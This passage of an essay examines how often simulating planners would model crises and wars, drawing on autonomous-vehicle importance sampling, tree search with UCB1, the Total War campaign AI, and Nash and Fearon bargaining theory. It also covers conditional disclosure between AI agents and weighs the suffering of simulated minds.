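Engineers already use these methods on a large scale to test automated vehicles. Crashes are rare, so these engineers have the same problem as the researchers counting nuclear wars. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) puts the crash rate of average American drivers at about 1.9 per million miles. Showing that an automated vehicle is equally safe can take hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving.

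To solve this, the researchers surrounded the tested vehicle with simulated cars that usually behave like real drivers. At selected moments, one chosen car may make a dangerous manoeuvre, such as cutting in, and a neural network sets the probability. If real drivers would cut in at such a moment once in 10,000 times and the network raises this to once in ten, a step in which the car cuts in gets a weight of 0.001. The researchers multiply the weights of all the steps to get the weight of the whole drive.

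The hard part was training the network by reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Crashes are so rare that almost all data from ordinary driving is useless for this. Feng and colleagues therefore discarded the data from moments when no crash was near and joined up the dangerous moments that remained, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. For 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway, they discarded 95.7% of the drives entirely and 99.78% of all time steps.

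The researchers dropped uneventful driving only from the training data, and the vehicle still drove the full distance in the tests. A strategist who copied this method would get more wars per run, but each run would still include the quiet years.

On the two-lane highway, accelerated testing cut the number of tests needed for a given precision from 190 million to an average of 91,000, a factor of about 2,100. The crash rate rose from about one in 6.3 million tests to about one in 310, which works out to about 30 crashes in the ordinary tests and about 290 in the accelerated ones. The same precision therefore took about ten times as many crashes, whereas in the ideal case it would have taken half as many. By the formula above, adjusted for the looser precision used here, the standard deviation of the weights was about three times their average.

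Even after the share of tests ending in a crash had grown 20,000-fold, more than 99% still ended without one. If a crisis is rare enough to begin with, it can be over-represented by a huge factor and still make up a small share of the simulations.

The researchers also ran about 3.15 million accelerated tests, many more than they needed for that precision, along with 234 million ordinary tests for comparison. Judging by the crash rates, the accelerated tests produced roughly 10,000 crashes and the ordinary ones about 37. The researchers used some of the extra tests to compare types and severities of crash, a small example of a more efficient method leading people to ask more questions.

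Testing also sped up by about 940 to 2,400 times in simulations of longer drives, wider roads and a German roundabout. On two test tracks, where a real car drove among virtual traffic, 156 and 117 tests were enough, compared with more than 20 million with the ordinary method.

However, one version of the training raised the crash rate sharply and still produced tests that underestimated how often the vehicle would really crash. A planner that pushed its share of crises as high as possible could likewise underestimate how often crises really happen.

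### Later versions, and tests without weights

*TeraSim* (2025), a traffic simulator, uses dense reinforcement learning to adjust how often dangerous events occur as the traffic changes. The claimed speed-up is 1,000 to 100,000 times, the same range as in the *Nature* paper.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the ideal rule of probability times consequence. It scores each possible manoeuvre by multiplying the probability that a driver makes it by the probability that it causes a crash. The second probability is unknown for the vehicle being tested, so the researchers substitute a model of a human driver. As is usual with these methods, an imperfect guess determines which manoeuvres are drawn, and the weights keep the estimate unbiased.

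In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues first checked their simulated traffic against Michigan's crash records. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the records. They then tested an open-source driving system over about 3,500 laps of a simulated town and estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about a thousand times the human rate.

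A strategist would find that check very hard to copy, because road traffic produces plenty of real crashes to compare with, but there has never been a war between two superintelligences. The weights also can't correct errors in a model's account of what causes war. Liu and colleagues say that simulating human driving accurately over long periods is still difficult, and driving is surely much easier to model than a government deciding whether to fight.

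Their assessment also includes a test meant to check whether the vehicle can handle particular situations, not to estimate a crash rate. The test draws more cases from the riskier situations but leaves out cases that are trivially safe and those where no driver could avoid a collision. Liu and colleagues also warn against testing only extreme cases, citing a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A strategist who followed the same rules would leave out hopeless wars and untroubled peace, and would spend considerable effort on situations that looked normal.

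Other testers look for crashes without weighting them. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) lists methods that steer the surrounding traffic towards a collision, including some that have a large language model write the collision directly. These methods can make almost every run a crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) objects that failure counts can mislead when testers don't relate their cases to real-world frequencies. This objection is serious if the tester wants to know how safe a vehicle is, but it matters much less to someone looking for faults to fix, or to a strategist who wants to see how a war might start and doesn't need to know how likely it is.

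## How searching for the best move against a rival selects branches

The sampling methods above treat war as an event with some probability, but a rival reacts to what the planner does. A planner choosing its next move mainly needs to find the move that will leave it best off after the rival replies. Adversarial search chooses a move by exploring the opponent's possible replies, as chess programs do. Each possible continuation from a decision point is a branch. A search can almost never follow every branch, so the crisis share depends on which ones the search method picks.

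### Minimax on a small tree

Suppose the power that wants its neighbour's land can negotiate, blockade the neighbour's ports or strike with its army, and the neighbour can either resist or give way. The table shows how good each ending is for the power, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Power's move | Neighbour resists | Neighbour gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiate | 0.7 (holds out for a high price) | 0.9 (sells cheaply) |
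| Blockade | 0.5 (gets supplies from an ally) | 0.8 (hands over the land) |
| Strike | 0.2 (fights back) | 1.0 (surrenders) |

Minimax, the classic method, assumes that the neighbour will choose whichever reply is worst for the power. Negotiating is then worth 0.7, a blockade 0.5 and a strike 0.2, so the power negotiates. In a deeper tree, the program works backwards from the final positions, taking the lowest payoff wherever the neighbour moves and the highest wherever the power moves.

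Alpha-beta pruning gets the same answer without examining every ending. Suppose the program examines negotiation first and finds that it is worth 0.7. It then turns to the blockade and finds that the neighbour can limit the power to 0.5 by resisting. That already makes the blockade worse than negotiating, so the program doesn't need to check what happens if the neighbour gives way. It rejects the strike for the same reason once it reaches the ending worth 0.2, so it examines four endings instead of six.

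The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had started with the strike and left negotiation until last, it would have had to examine all six. With b moves available at every turn, a program looking d turns ahead examines b^d endings with plain minimax, but only about 2b^(d/2) with alpha-beta pruning and the best possible order. Świechowski, Godlewski and colleagues (2021), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search*, put the number of moves in a chess position at about 35. Looking four turns ahead would then mean examining about 1.5 million endings without pruning, and about 2,450 with pruning and the best order.

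In the small tree, pruning removed both endings in which the neighbour gives in to force, but kept the war. The program can reject a move after finding just one good reply, and fighting back is often a good reply to an attack. Pruning therefore reduces the number of branches that begin with violence, but those it keeps may be the ones in which the violence lasts longest.

### Monte Carlo tree search

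Monte Carlo tree search spends more of its runs on moves that have done well so far. According to Świechowski and colleagues, it took computer Go from the level of an average amateur to that of an advanced one. It needs no knowledge of a game except the rules, and it repeats four steps:

1. Selection. Starting from the present position, the program moves down the part of the tree that it has already stored, choosing a move at each position.
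2. Expansion. When it reaches the edge of the stored tree, it adds a new position.
3. Simulation. It plays on from there to the end, in the basic version by choosing moves at random.
4. Backpropagation. It passes the result back up the path it took and updates the average payoff of every move along the way.

The selection step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that the program has hardly tried. The usual solution comes from Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, who studied a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown average payoffs. Under their rule, UCB1, the gambler tries each machine once and after that always plays the one with the highest score:

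score = average payoff + √(2 ln n / n_j)

Here n is the number of plays so far and n_j is the number of times the gambler has played machine j. The second term is an exploration bonus, which shrinks as the gambler learns more about that machine. Suppose the power has made 100 trials: 80 negotiations averaging 0.7, 15 blockades averaging 0.5 and 5 strikes averaging 0.2. Their scores are 1.04, 1.28 and 1.56, so the next trial is a strike, even though strikes have the lowest average.

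This doesn't happen often. Auer and colleagues proved that if a machine's average payoff is lower than the best machine's by Δ, the expected number of times the gambler plays it is at most

8 ln n / Δ² + 1 + π²/3

For 10,000 trials and true payoffs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the bound allows about 1,850 blockades and 300 strikes, which leaves at least 7,800 negotiations. The actual share of negotiations should be even larger. Each trial of a move lowers its bonus, so the three scores end up roughly equal. Treating them as equal gives the figures in the first row below, and the other rows apply the same approximation to different payoffs.

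| Payoffs (negotiate, blockade, strike) | Negotiations | Blockades | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 | 9,630 | 310 | 60 |
| 0.7, 0.65, 0.2 | 8,020 | 1,920 | 60 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 | 60 | 310 | 9,630 |
| 0.1, 0.5, 0.2 | 90 | 9,750 | 160 |

Tomasik thought AIs at war might use an improved form of this search. Most of its runs explore whichever move has the highest payoff for the searcher, whether or not that move leads to battle. When negotiating has the highest payoff, nearly all the runs are negotiations. When the payoffs of negotiating and striking are swapped, as in the third row, nearly all the runs are strikes.

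Even in the first row, the power tries coercion 370 times in simulation and then never uses it in reality, so the search over-represents crises a little. This over-representation shrinks as the search gets longer, because the bound on the number of strikes grows only with the logarithm of n. A million trials would allow at most about 450 strikes, or 0.045% of trials. By contrast, a planner using importance sampling could make half its runs wars, however many runs it made.

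Coercion makes up a larger share of branches when it is almost as good as the best move. In the second row, raising the blockade's payoff from 0.5 to 0.65 makes blockades six times as common, although negotiating is still the power's best move.

### From one choice to a tree

The bound of Auer and colleagues applies to a single choice that the gambler makes repeatedly. In a tree, the payoff of an early move depends on later choices, which change as the search learns. Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, who applied UCB1 to trees in 2006, argued that the search would still settle on the best move. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, found the 2006 proof incomplete because it needs a kind of independence that the results in a tree don't have.

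Shah and colleagues proved convergence for a different bonus, proportional to n^(1/4)/√n_j, which leads to more exploration. If the constant of proportionality is 1, the first row of the table becomes about 8,670 negotiations, 1,060 blockades and 270 strikes. Coercion then takes up 13% of the runs instead of 4%, though its share still falls as the search continues. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends this kind of proof to risk-averse searchers, which would presumably try gambles such as a surprise attack less often.

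A tree search can also favour the wrong move for a long time. Munos (2014), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that in the worst case the payoff lost to bad choices can grow as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the depth of the tree. Such trees may be rare, but Świechowski and colleagues describe a more ordinary failure in games like chess, where a move can look excellent until the program finds the reply that refutes it. A surprise strike could easily be such a move, and the search could give it thousands of runs that its true payoff doesn't justify before finding the neighbour's counter-attack.

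Random play in the simulation step may matter more than any of this. Suppose that after the opening move each side makes ten further decisions, each chosen at random from three moves, one of which is a strike. More than 99.9% of the runs will then contain a strike, even among those that began with an offer to negotiate. Real leaders don't choose at random, and a planner designed to give accurate answers would replace random moves with a realistic model of both governments. Game programmers often make a similar change and call the resulting simulations heavy playouts. If the chance of a strike at each decision were one in a thousand, only about 2% of the runs would contain one, so a search that uses random moves could simulate far more violence than one that uses realistic moves.

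### When the contest is already a war

Tomasik's example, the campaign AI of *Total War: Rome II*, shows how a search can consist almost entirely of military moves. In an interview for *How Total War AI is evolving to be more fun* (CA KingGobbo, 2021), Tim Gosling, the series' AI technical director at Creative Assembly, said the studio adopted Monte Carlo tree search for *Rome II*, together with a system of tasks, to move armies and agents around the map. Separate parts of the program handle diplomacy and construction.

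Cakmak and Davidson describe this division in *The Mighty Challenge of Modelling Geopolitical Behaviour in Total War*, a set of slides about the series' campaign AI in general. A diplomacy system lists possible goals, such as declaring war on a disliked faction or asking for peace, and ranks them by the faction's personality. It then evaluates possible deals on economic, strategic and other grounds. The task system creates jobs, such as attacking one region or defending another, and the tree search decides which armies do which jobs and in what order. The slides' code for attacking neighbouring regions considers only regions whose owners are already at war with the faction.

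So another part of the program decides whether to go to war, and the tree search then works out only how to fight. This fits Tomasik's passage, which is explicitly about interactions during warfare, but it gives no reason to think that a search free to choose between war and peace would mostly simulate war.

The program also simulates little of a war in detail. It decides how large an attack should be by adding up the strength of the defending armies and the garrison, then recommends twice the minimum force required. It removes attacks that would fail from the search, so it spends less time on disastrous offensives than a thorough military planner might. And it doesn't always make the best move it can find. Gosling explained that the AI is mainly meant to entertain, and that his team made it misjudge distances on purpose because players hated chasing armies that always stopped just out of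 reach.

A real wartime planner's choices would be restricted in the same way. If the power and its neighbour were already fighting, the planner might have to choose between shelling a city, besieging it and bypassing it. The search would still favour the most useful option, which could be the least destructive, but all three would occur in crisis runs, so the crisis share would be close to 100% whichever it favoured.

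### Hostile opponents and narrow payoffs

Minimax assumes the opponent will always make the move that is worst for the searcher. This is accurate in chess, where one side's gain is the other's loss. But neighbouring states both lose from most wars, so a planner that uses minimax to model them will expect more resistance than it would meet.

This can reduce the number of wars the search simulates. In the earlier example, the planner chooses between a safe offer of 100 for the land and a low offer of 60, which is slightly better on average but has a 10% chance of starting a war. Over 10,000 trials, a UCB1 search would test the low offer about 7,600 times and simulate about 760 wars. If the planner instead assumed that the neighbour would always refuse the low offer, the search would test it only about 20 times, each ending in war, and use the remaining trials on the safe offer.

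Assuming the neighbour is hostile leads to more simulated violence when it makes the peaceful options look bad as well. If the planner believes that the neighbour would use any talks to arm itself, the payoff of negotiating might drop from 0.7 to 0.1. In this case, shown in the last row of the table, the blockade becomes the best move and gets almost all the runs. A planner convinced that the neighbour will attack regardless of what the planner does would simulate only war.

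The payoff may also leave out harm to civilians. Suppose a power counts only territory and its own losses, so that a strike that kills many of its neighbour's civilians is worth 0.7 and the only alternative, negotiating, is worth 0.65. The search would then simulate about 8,100 strikes in 10,000 trials. If the power subtracted just 0.1 for the civilian deaths, the search would simulate about 1,900. A small penalty for civilian deaths can therefore change the search greatly when a peaceful move is nearly as good as a violent one, but it would change almost nothing if the strike were worth 0.7 and negotiating 0.2.

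If the payoff leaves people out, the search neither seeks nor avoids their suffering. Among several possible strikes, it would favour those that won with little loss or effort for the attacker. That would sometimes mean forcing a quick surrender and sometimes bombing a city that couldn't shoot back. A power can also spare the population out of self-interest, since it has a reason not to destroy ports it wants to use after capturing them.

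### Games with hidden information

Chess players can see the whole board, but a government doesn't know its rival's secret alliances or how much pressure the rival's leaders can stand. Poker players face the same problem. Tree search can deal with it by guessing the unknown facts, searching as if the guess were true, and repeating this with other guesses. The strongest poker programs have instead relied on counterfactual regret minimization, which distributes its computation very differently.

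The program plays against itself over many passes. For each move at each decision, it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much better that move would have done than the mix of moves it was using. On the next pass, it plays moves with probability proportional to their regret and drops those whose regret is negative.

Suppose the power starts by choosing equally among negotiating, the blockade and the strike, which have payoffs of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. Its average payoff is 0.47, so the regrets are +0.23, +0.03 and −0.27. On the second pass, it negotiates seven times out of eight, blockades once in eight and never strikes. From the third pass on, it only negotiates. But on every pass, the basic version of the method still calculates what each move would have earned. If all three moves lead to equally large trees, a third of the branches it examines begin with a strike, compared with less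 than 1% for UCB1.

In this example the repetition is wasteful because the payoffs never change. In poker they keep changing, because the opponent is learning too. A player that stops bluffing soon finds that nobody calls its good hands, so bluffing less often may turn out to be worse than it looked. Similarly, if the neighbour learned that the power would never strike, it might hold out for a much higher price, and the power would need an up-to-date estimate of what a strike would achieve. The value of a threat depends heavily on moves like this strike, which may never happen.

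The word "counterfactual" means that the method weights each later situation by the probability that luck and the opponent's choices would lead there, as if the player had deliberately steered towards it. A battlefield that the power could reach only by striking first therefore keeps its full weight, however rarely the power's strategy includes a strike.

This is the strongest reason to expect an adversarial search to over-represent conflict even when peace gives the best result. But the figure of a third doesn't apply generally. Programmers can have most passes skip moves with a very bad record, and many rarely made moves are harmless, such as an absurdly generous offer. The method's guarantee is also weaker outside poker. When two players have exactly opposed interests, its average strategy approaches an equilibrium, in which neither can do better by changing strategy alone. The sides in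 a land dispute don't have exactly opposed interests, because both would lose from a war.

### Full societies or learned estimates

So far each trial has counted as a run, but a trial in a search can be anything from a full simulation of a country to a single addition. Simulating every trial in the detail that Tomasik expects would take a huge amount of computation. If the neighbour has 10 million people and each of 10,000 trials covers a year, the search simulates 100 billion years of life, about as much as everyone on Earth lives in twelve years.

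Game programs avoid this kind of heavy computation wherever they can. Świechowski and colleagues say that a simplified model of the game made tree search usable in *Rome II*. Other programs stop a simulation early and estimate who is ahead. As Shah and colleagues explain, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, uses a neural network to estimate how good a new position is. AlphaZero, its successor for Go, chess and shogi, does the same, so neither has to play the game out during the search. A strategist with a similar network could estimate the result of a blockade without simulating any people in the ports, unless the network itself did enough person-like computation to be conscious.

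But the network needs examples to learn from. AlphaZero trained on millions of games against itself, which was feasible because a computer can play a game of Go quickly and the rules settle who has won. Nobody has a record of past wars with a new rival, and the planner doesn't know the rules of such a war, so it might have to simulate many societies in full just to produce training examples. The search would also influence which societies it simulated, since a program like AlphaZero learns from positions its own search led to.

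Shah and colleagues analysed how many samples this could take when tree search is combined with a simple learning method that estimates the value of a position from similar ones. The number grows roughly as (1/ε)^(d+4), where ε is the largest error allowed and d is the number of quantities needed to describe a position. For an error of 0.1, that is about a million samples when d is 2, but 100 trillion when d is 10. They also cite a lower limit of roughly (1/ε)^(d+2), so in the worst case no method could do much better. A neural network can need far fewer samples if the problem has regularities to exploit, as Go evidently does. Societies have regularities too, but it isn't clear that they hold during a war.

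A trained network can serve many decisions, so the full simulations needed to train it would be spread over all of them. A sensible planner would probably use quick estimates to reject most moves and simulate only a few finalists in full. It would choose the plans that look best for itself and the rival's replies that could damage those plans most. A power inclined to negotiate would then run its most detailed simulations on negotiations and the ways they could break down, while a power inclined to strike would run them on the war.

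## Why bargainers simulate wars that never happen

Two sides in a dispute both want to know how a war between them would go, even if neither intends to fight, because the terms of a peaceful deal depend on it. If one side could easily seize a strip of the other's land, the owner has a reason to sell it cheaply. If the attack would probably fail, the owner can demand a higher price. A search for the best move gradually stops testing moves that turn out badly, but bargainers can't drop war from their simulations so easily.

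### The disagreement point

Economists call what each party gets if bargaining fails the disagreement point. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked which agreement two fully rational and equally skilled bargainers would reach from a given disagreement point. He required that no other available deal be better for both, and that bargainers in identical positions gain equally. He also required that if they would choose some deal from a long list, they would choose the same deal from any shorter list that still included it. He proved that only one rule meets these conditions. The bargainers choose the deal that maximises

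(u_A − d_A) × (u_B − d_B)

where u is what each party gets from the deal and d is what it gets at the disagreement point. When the parties are dividing a fixed sum of money and each values every extra unit equally, each gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what they jointly save by agreeing. If A's disagreement payoff then rises by 10 and B's stays the same, A's share of the deal rises by 5.

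Nash limited this first paper to cases in which neither party can affect the other without its consent. War breaks that condition, and he dealt with threats in a later paper.

### Fearon's model of war and bargaining

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since war is costly and both could do better by agreeing beforehand on the same result. In his model, states A and B divide a territory of size 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and the war costs the two sides c_A and c_B. A can therefore expect p − c_A from war, and B can expect 1 − p − c_B. If they care only about averages, both prefer to war any division that gives A a share between

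p − c_A and p + c_B

Say A would win with probability 0.6, and war would cost A 0.1 and B 0.15. Both then prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to war. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. Its width is the combined cost of the war, so a range exists whenever war costs something and the sides agree on the odds. Nash's rule gives A the midpoint, 0.625. If A's chance of winning were 0.7, the whole range would move up by 0.1, and so would A's share of the deal.

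The range can disappear when the two sides disagree about who would win. If A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, it won't accept less than 0.7. If B believes A's chance is only 0.5, it won't concede more than 0.65, so no division satisfies both. In this example, a deal is possible only if the two estimates differ by less than 0.25, the combined cost of the war.

Fearon's historical case is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Russians refused to make real concessions because they thought Japan was too weak to dare attack.

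The model also assumes that the sides can divide whatever is in dispute. Fearon thinks they usually could, in principle, by adding money or other issues to the deal. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and President McKinley considered buying Cuba from Spain in 1898 to avoid a war over it.

### Agreeing on the odds

Simulation is one way to settle a disagreement about the odds. The two sides can use plain Monte Carlo simulation again, this time counting the share of simulated wars that A wins. For that share to be within a margin m of A's true chance with 95% confidence, the number of wars has to be about

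N = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m²

With p at 0.6 and a margin of 0.05, this comes to 369 wars, all for a deal under which nobody fights.

All these runs are crisis runs, because a run that ends in a deal doesn't show who would have won a war. Importance sampling can't change that, since it could only shift the draws between wars that A wins and wars that B wins. The share of crisis runs also doesn't depend on how likely a real war is, because even if everyone is sure that the two sides will reach a deal, they still need the odds of each side winning a war to set the deal's terms.

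| Margin of error | Simulated wars |
|---|---|
| 0.125 | 60 |
| 0.05 | 369 |
| 0.01 | 9,220 |

A and B don't need precise estimates to reach a peaceful deal. If they run separate simulations and both estimates are within 0.125 of the truth, the estimates can't differ by more than 0.25, so 60 simulated wars each would usually be enough to leave some room for a deal. If both sides accept the result of one joint simulation, the bargaining range keeps its full width even if the estimate is poor. But A could lose a twentieth of the territory through an error of 0.05. If the territory is large enough, A has a reason to pay for 369 simulated wars, or even 9,220.

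More runs reduce only the random error. Fearon argues that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate, so when such states disagree, at least one must know something the other doesn't. In 1904, Japan had better intelligence about Russia's forces in the region and knew more than Russia did about the Japanese army's recent reforms and training. If Russia had simulated the war 369 times using its own picture of the Japanese army, it would probably have become more confident in the wrong answer.

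Simulation is more helpful when both sides have the same facts but disagree because the war is too complicated to think through. Fearon also mentions this cause, though he doesn't count it as fully rational.

### Simulating a rival under threat

Two sides can agree on the odds and still end up at war, because A may not know how much B minds fighting. Suppose A's chance of winning is still 0.6 and its cost still 0.1, but B's cost is 0.15 with a probability of 80% and 0.05 otherwise. B would concede 0.75 in the first case but only 0.65 in the second. As with the two offers for the neighbour's land, A can play safe, here by demanding 0.65, which B will certainly accept. If A demands 0.75 instead, there is an 80% chance that B accepts and a 20% chance of a war worth 0.5 to A, for an average of 0.7. A therefore makes the larger demand and accepts the risk of war. If it knew B's cost, it would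 average 0.73 without fighting.

A can't find out just by asking B, because B would give whatever answer led to the smallest demand. Fearon shows that announcements that require no sacrifice generally don't change the risk of war. In July 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia wouldn't tolerate military measures against Serbia, but German leaders had expected some bluster and largely ignored him. Mobilising an army is more convincing because it requires sacrifice, but it can itself make war more likely.

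With a good model of B's cabinet, A could get around the bluffing by watching what the simulated ministers do when the deadline passes, instead of relying on what they announce beforehand. The ministers have to believe the threat is real, so each run contains an act of coercion and is a crisis run even if it stops as soon as they answer. How often simulated leaders choose to fight is a separate question, on which actual war games offer some evidence.

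Sometimes A can't stop there. The ministers might refuse at first but give in after two months of blockade, when hungry crowds fill the capital. To find out whether they would, A has to carry out the threat in the simulation and model at least part of the public.

A threat also has to be believable. Suppose A holds 0.55 of the territory and demands another 0.1. War would leave A with only 0.5 on average, so B can reasonably doubt that A would start one. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) describes a way around this problem, which he calls "the threat that leaves something to chance". A takes a step that might lead to war even if A never chooses it, such as sending warships into a crowded strait.

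B would lose 0.1 by conceding and 0.2 from a war, so it should concede only if it thinks the risk of war is above 50%. A wants to find this threshold, because a smaller risk wouldn't make B concede and a larger one would be needlessly dangerous. A might run 100 simulations each at risk levels of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. B would refuse in all 400. About 100 of them would end in war if A let them play out, but a careful planner would stop each run when B refuses.

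### Choosing the worst threat

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory to bargainers who can threaten each other. Each side first chooses a threat, which it must carry out if they fail to agree. The two threats together determine the disagreement point, and the sides then bargain as before. When they are dividing a territory of size 1, A's share of the deal is

(1 + d_A − d_B)/2

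A can therefore gain from a threat that lowers its own disagreement payoff, as long as it lowers B's by more. In the example, A might threaten to bomb B's cities rather than fight at the border. Suppose this leaves A's chance of winning at 0.6 but raises the cost of war to 0.2 for A and 0.45 for B.

| A's threat | A's payoff from war | B's payoff from war | A's share of the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
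| Border war | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Bombing cities | 0.4 | −0.05 | 0.725 |

A would do worse fighting the bombing war than the border war, but threatening to bomb gets it a better deal. A tree search choosing a move for A to carry out would soon concentrate on the border war. A bargainer has to examine the bombing closely, because the more damage it would do to B, the larger A's share of the deal. The suffering of the simulated people, a by-product in most of the examples so far, is here part of what A is trying to measure, at least to the extent that B's government cares about its people.

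B also chooses a threat. If each side has ten threats to consider, there are 100 combinations, and running each one 369 times would take 36,900 simulated wars for a single deal. Rough estimates would rule out many of these combinations in advance.

All this depends on the threats being binding. If B knows that A would back down rather than bomb, the bombing has no effect on the deal and A has no reason to simulate it. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, provide a firmer foundation for Nash's model and apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in repeated dealings than in Nash's one-off setting. Long-standing rivals may therefore have more reason to study terrible threats than strangers who meet once.

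When neither side can make a believable threat of war, the disagreement point may be the present situation. Suppose A holds 0.55 of the territory, B holds 0.45, and both would lose from a border war. Failed talks would then leave things as they are. A rough estimate would be enough to show that war would hurt both sides, and any detailed simulations would be of an uneasy peace.

### Exploring deals and estimating losses

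The deal in Fearon's model is a single number, but most real deals have many parts, and a bargainer has to explore those parts too. In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack own nine goods between them. There are 512 ways to allocate the goods and only one disagreement point, in which each man keeps what he has. Under Nash's rule, Bill trades four of his goods for three of Jack's, which gives Bill a gain of 12 in utility and Jack a gain of 5.

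If a bargainer simulated each of 512 possible deals once and the war 369 times, wars would make up 42% of the runs. If it simulated each deal as often as the war, that share would fall to about 0.2%. Nash needs no simulation to value his deals, because he adds up the values of the goods. A treaty is harder to value, since its effects depend on how both societies behave for years.

A bargainer also has to check whether the deal would last. Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power can cause war when the sides can't commit to a deal. One of his examples is bargaining over something that affects future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights. If the strip of land includes the hills above the neighbour's capital, the power could use them to demand more next year, and the neighbour might prefer to fight now. Agreeing on today's odds wouldn't solve that problem, so simulating a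 war wouldn't always prevent a real one. Testing whether a deal would last takes long simulations, most of which will be peaceful if the deal is good.

Simulating these wars may not require simulating anyone who could be harmed. Fearon's model uses only three facts about a war, which are A's chance of winning, A's losses from fighting and B's losses from fighting. Running such a model 369 times would hurt no one. A planner could estimate the three values from troop numbers, supplies and casualty rates in earlier wars, much as the Federal Reserve estimates loan losses in its stress test.

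But minds do affect the result. Fearon lists the population's willingness to fight a long war among the things a state may know about itself but its rivals may not. A planner might capture this with a few numbers from past wars, or it might need a detailed model of the public if the rival is of a new kind. The planner would also need to know how B's leaders weigh casualties, but a model of the leaders would be enough for that.

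### Disclosure instead of simulation

A and B could also share the information that each is trying to work out about the other. Fearon points out that both could gain from this, since it would reveal deals that they prefer to war. If they can prove their disclosures are true, under many conditions everyone ends up disclosing, because strong countries want to show their strength and a country that refuses inspection therefore looks weak.

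*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives an example in which this fails. Country 1 doesn't know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. Country 2 also has a weak point at one of two sites, and inspectors who came to assess its army would learn which. Country 1 won't risk a sneak attack while it has to guess the site, because it would lose more by attacking the wrong one than it would gain by attacking the right one. A strong country 2 may therefore refuse inspection to protect its weak point. If country 1 thinks a strong army is unlikely enough, it offers a strong country 2 too little, and the two go to war.

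DiGiovanni and Clifton propose making disclosure conditional. Each side commits to reveal its information and keep to an agreed deal only if the other has made a matching commitment. Otherwise, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. Country 2 can then admit the inspectors, because country 1 has committed not to use what they learn. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such commitments can support any outcome that gives each side at least as much as it would expect under punishment. These outcomes include every efficient one, so the two countries can avoid the war.

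Computer programs could make such commitments by reading each other's code. This could create an endless loop, in which A's program checks what B's would do, which depends on what A's would do, and so on. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by having each program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheater can exploit this, but gains at most (1 − ε)^−2 − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε is 1%.

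This method still involves simulation, since each program runs the other to see how it would respond. The checking stops only when two levels in a row meet a condition that has probability ε at each level. With ε at 1%, that takes about 10,000 levels on average. If the programs were whole minds, this could mean running them many times, but those minds would be deciding whether to share information and keep to a deal, not living through a war.

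DiGiovanni and Clifton also suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's full code and report back only what the agents had agreed to disclose. If a copy tried to leak anything else, the box would delete its contents. This inspection would replace many simulations of cabinets under threat.

Disclosure wouldn't remove all need for war simulations. Two sides with the same facts may still need to calculate who would win, though they could share one set of 369 wars instead of running two. Because punishments support the deal, they would also still face the question of what each side would suffer if it refused. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that present institutions and AI systems lack the transparency and the power to commit that their method requires. Independently trained AIs might not be able to understand each other's commitments.

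Even truthful disclosure can be manipulative. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) describes a game in which player A judges each move by its worst possible result. Player B truthfully commits to a particular reply if A moves left. This makes that move look safer, so A moves left, and B gets a payoff of 3 instead of 2. A bargainer who suspects that a rival is choosing which truths to reveal may want to run its own simulations.

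### Weighing simulated wars against a real one

If a simulation prevents a real war, the suffering inside it might be worth accepting. Let N be the number of simulated wars, s the suffering in each as a fraction of the suffering in the real war, and Δ the amount by which the simulations reduce the chance of the real war. Expected total suffering falls only if

N × s < Δ

If 369 simulated wars prevent a real war that was otherwise certain, they reduce expected suffering only if each contains less than about 0.27% of the suffering in the real war. If they remove a 20% risk of war, the limit is about 0.05%. Simulations as large, long and vivid as the real war would far exceed both limits.

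Simulations with fewer sentient inhabitants could pass this test. If only one inhabitant in a thousand were sentient and everything else matched the real war, 369 simulated wars would contain about 37% as much suffering as the real one. That would be too much to justify removing a 20% risk of war, but 60 such wars would contain 6% as much suffering, which would be acceptable. The bargainer could also reuse the results in later negotiations with the same rival.

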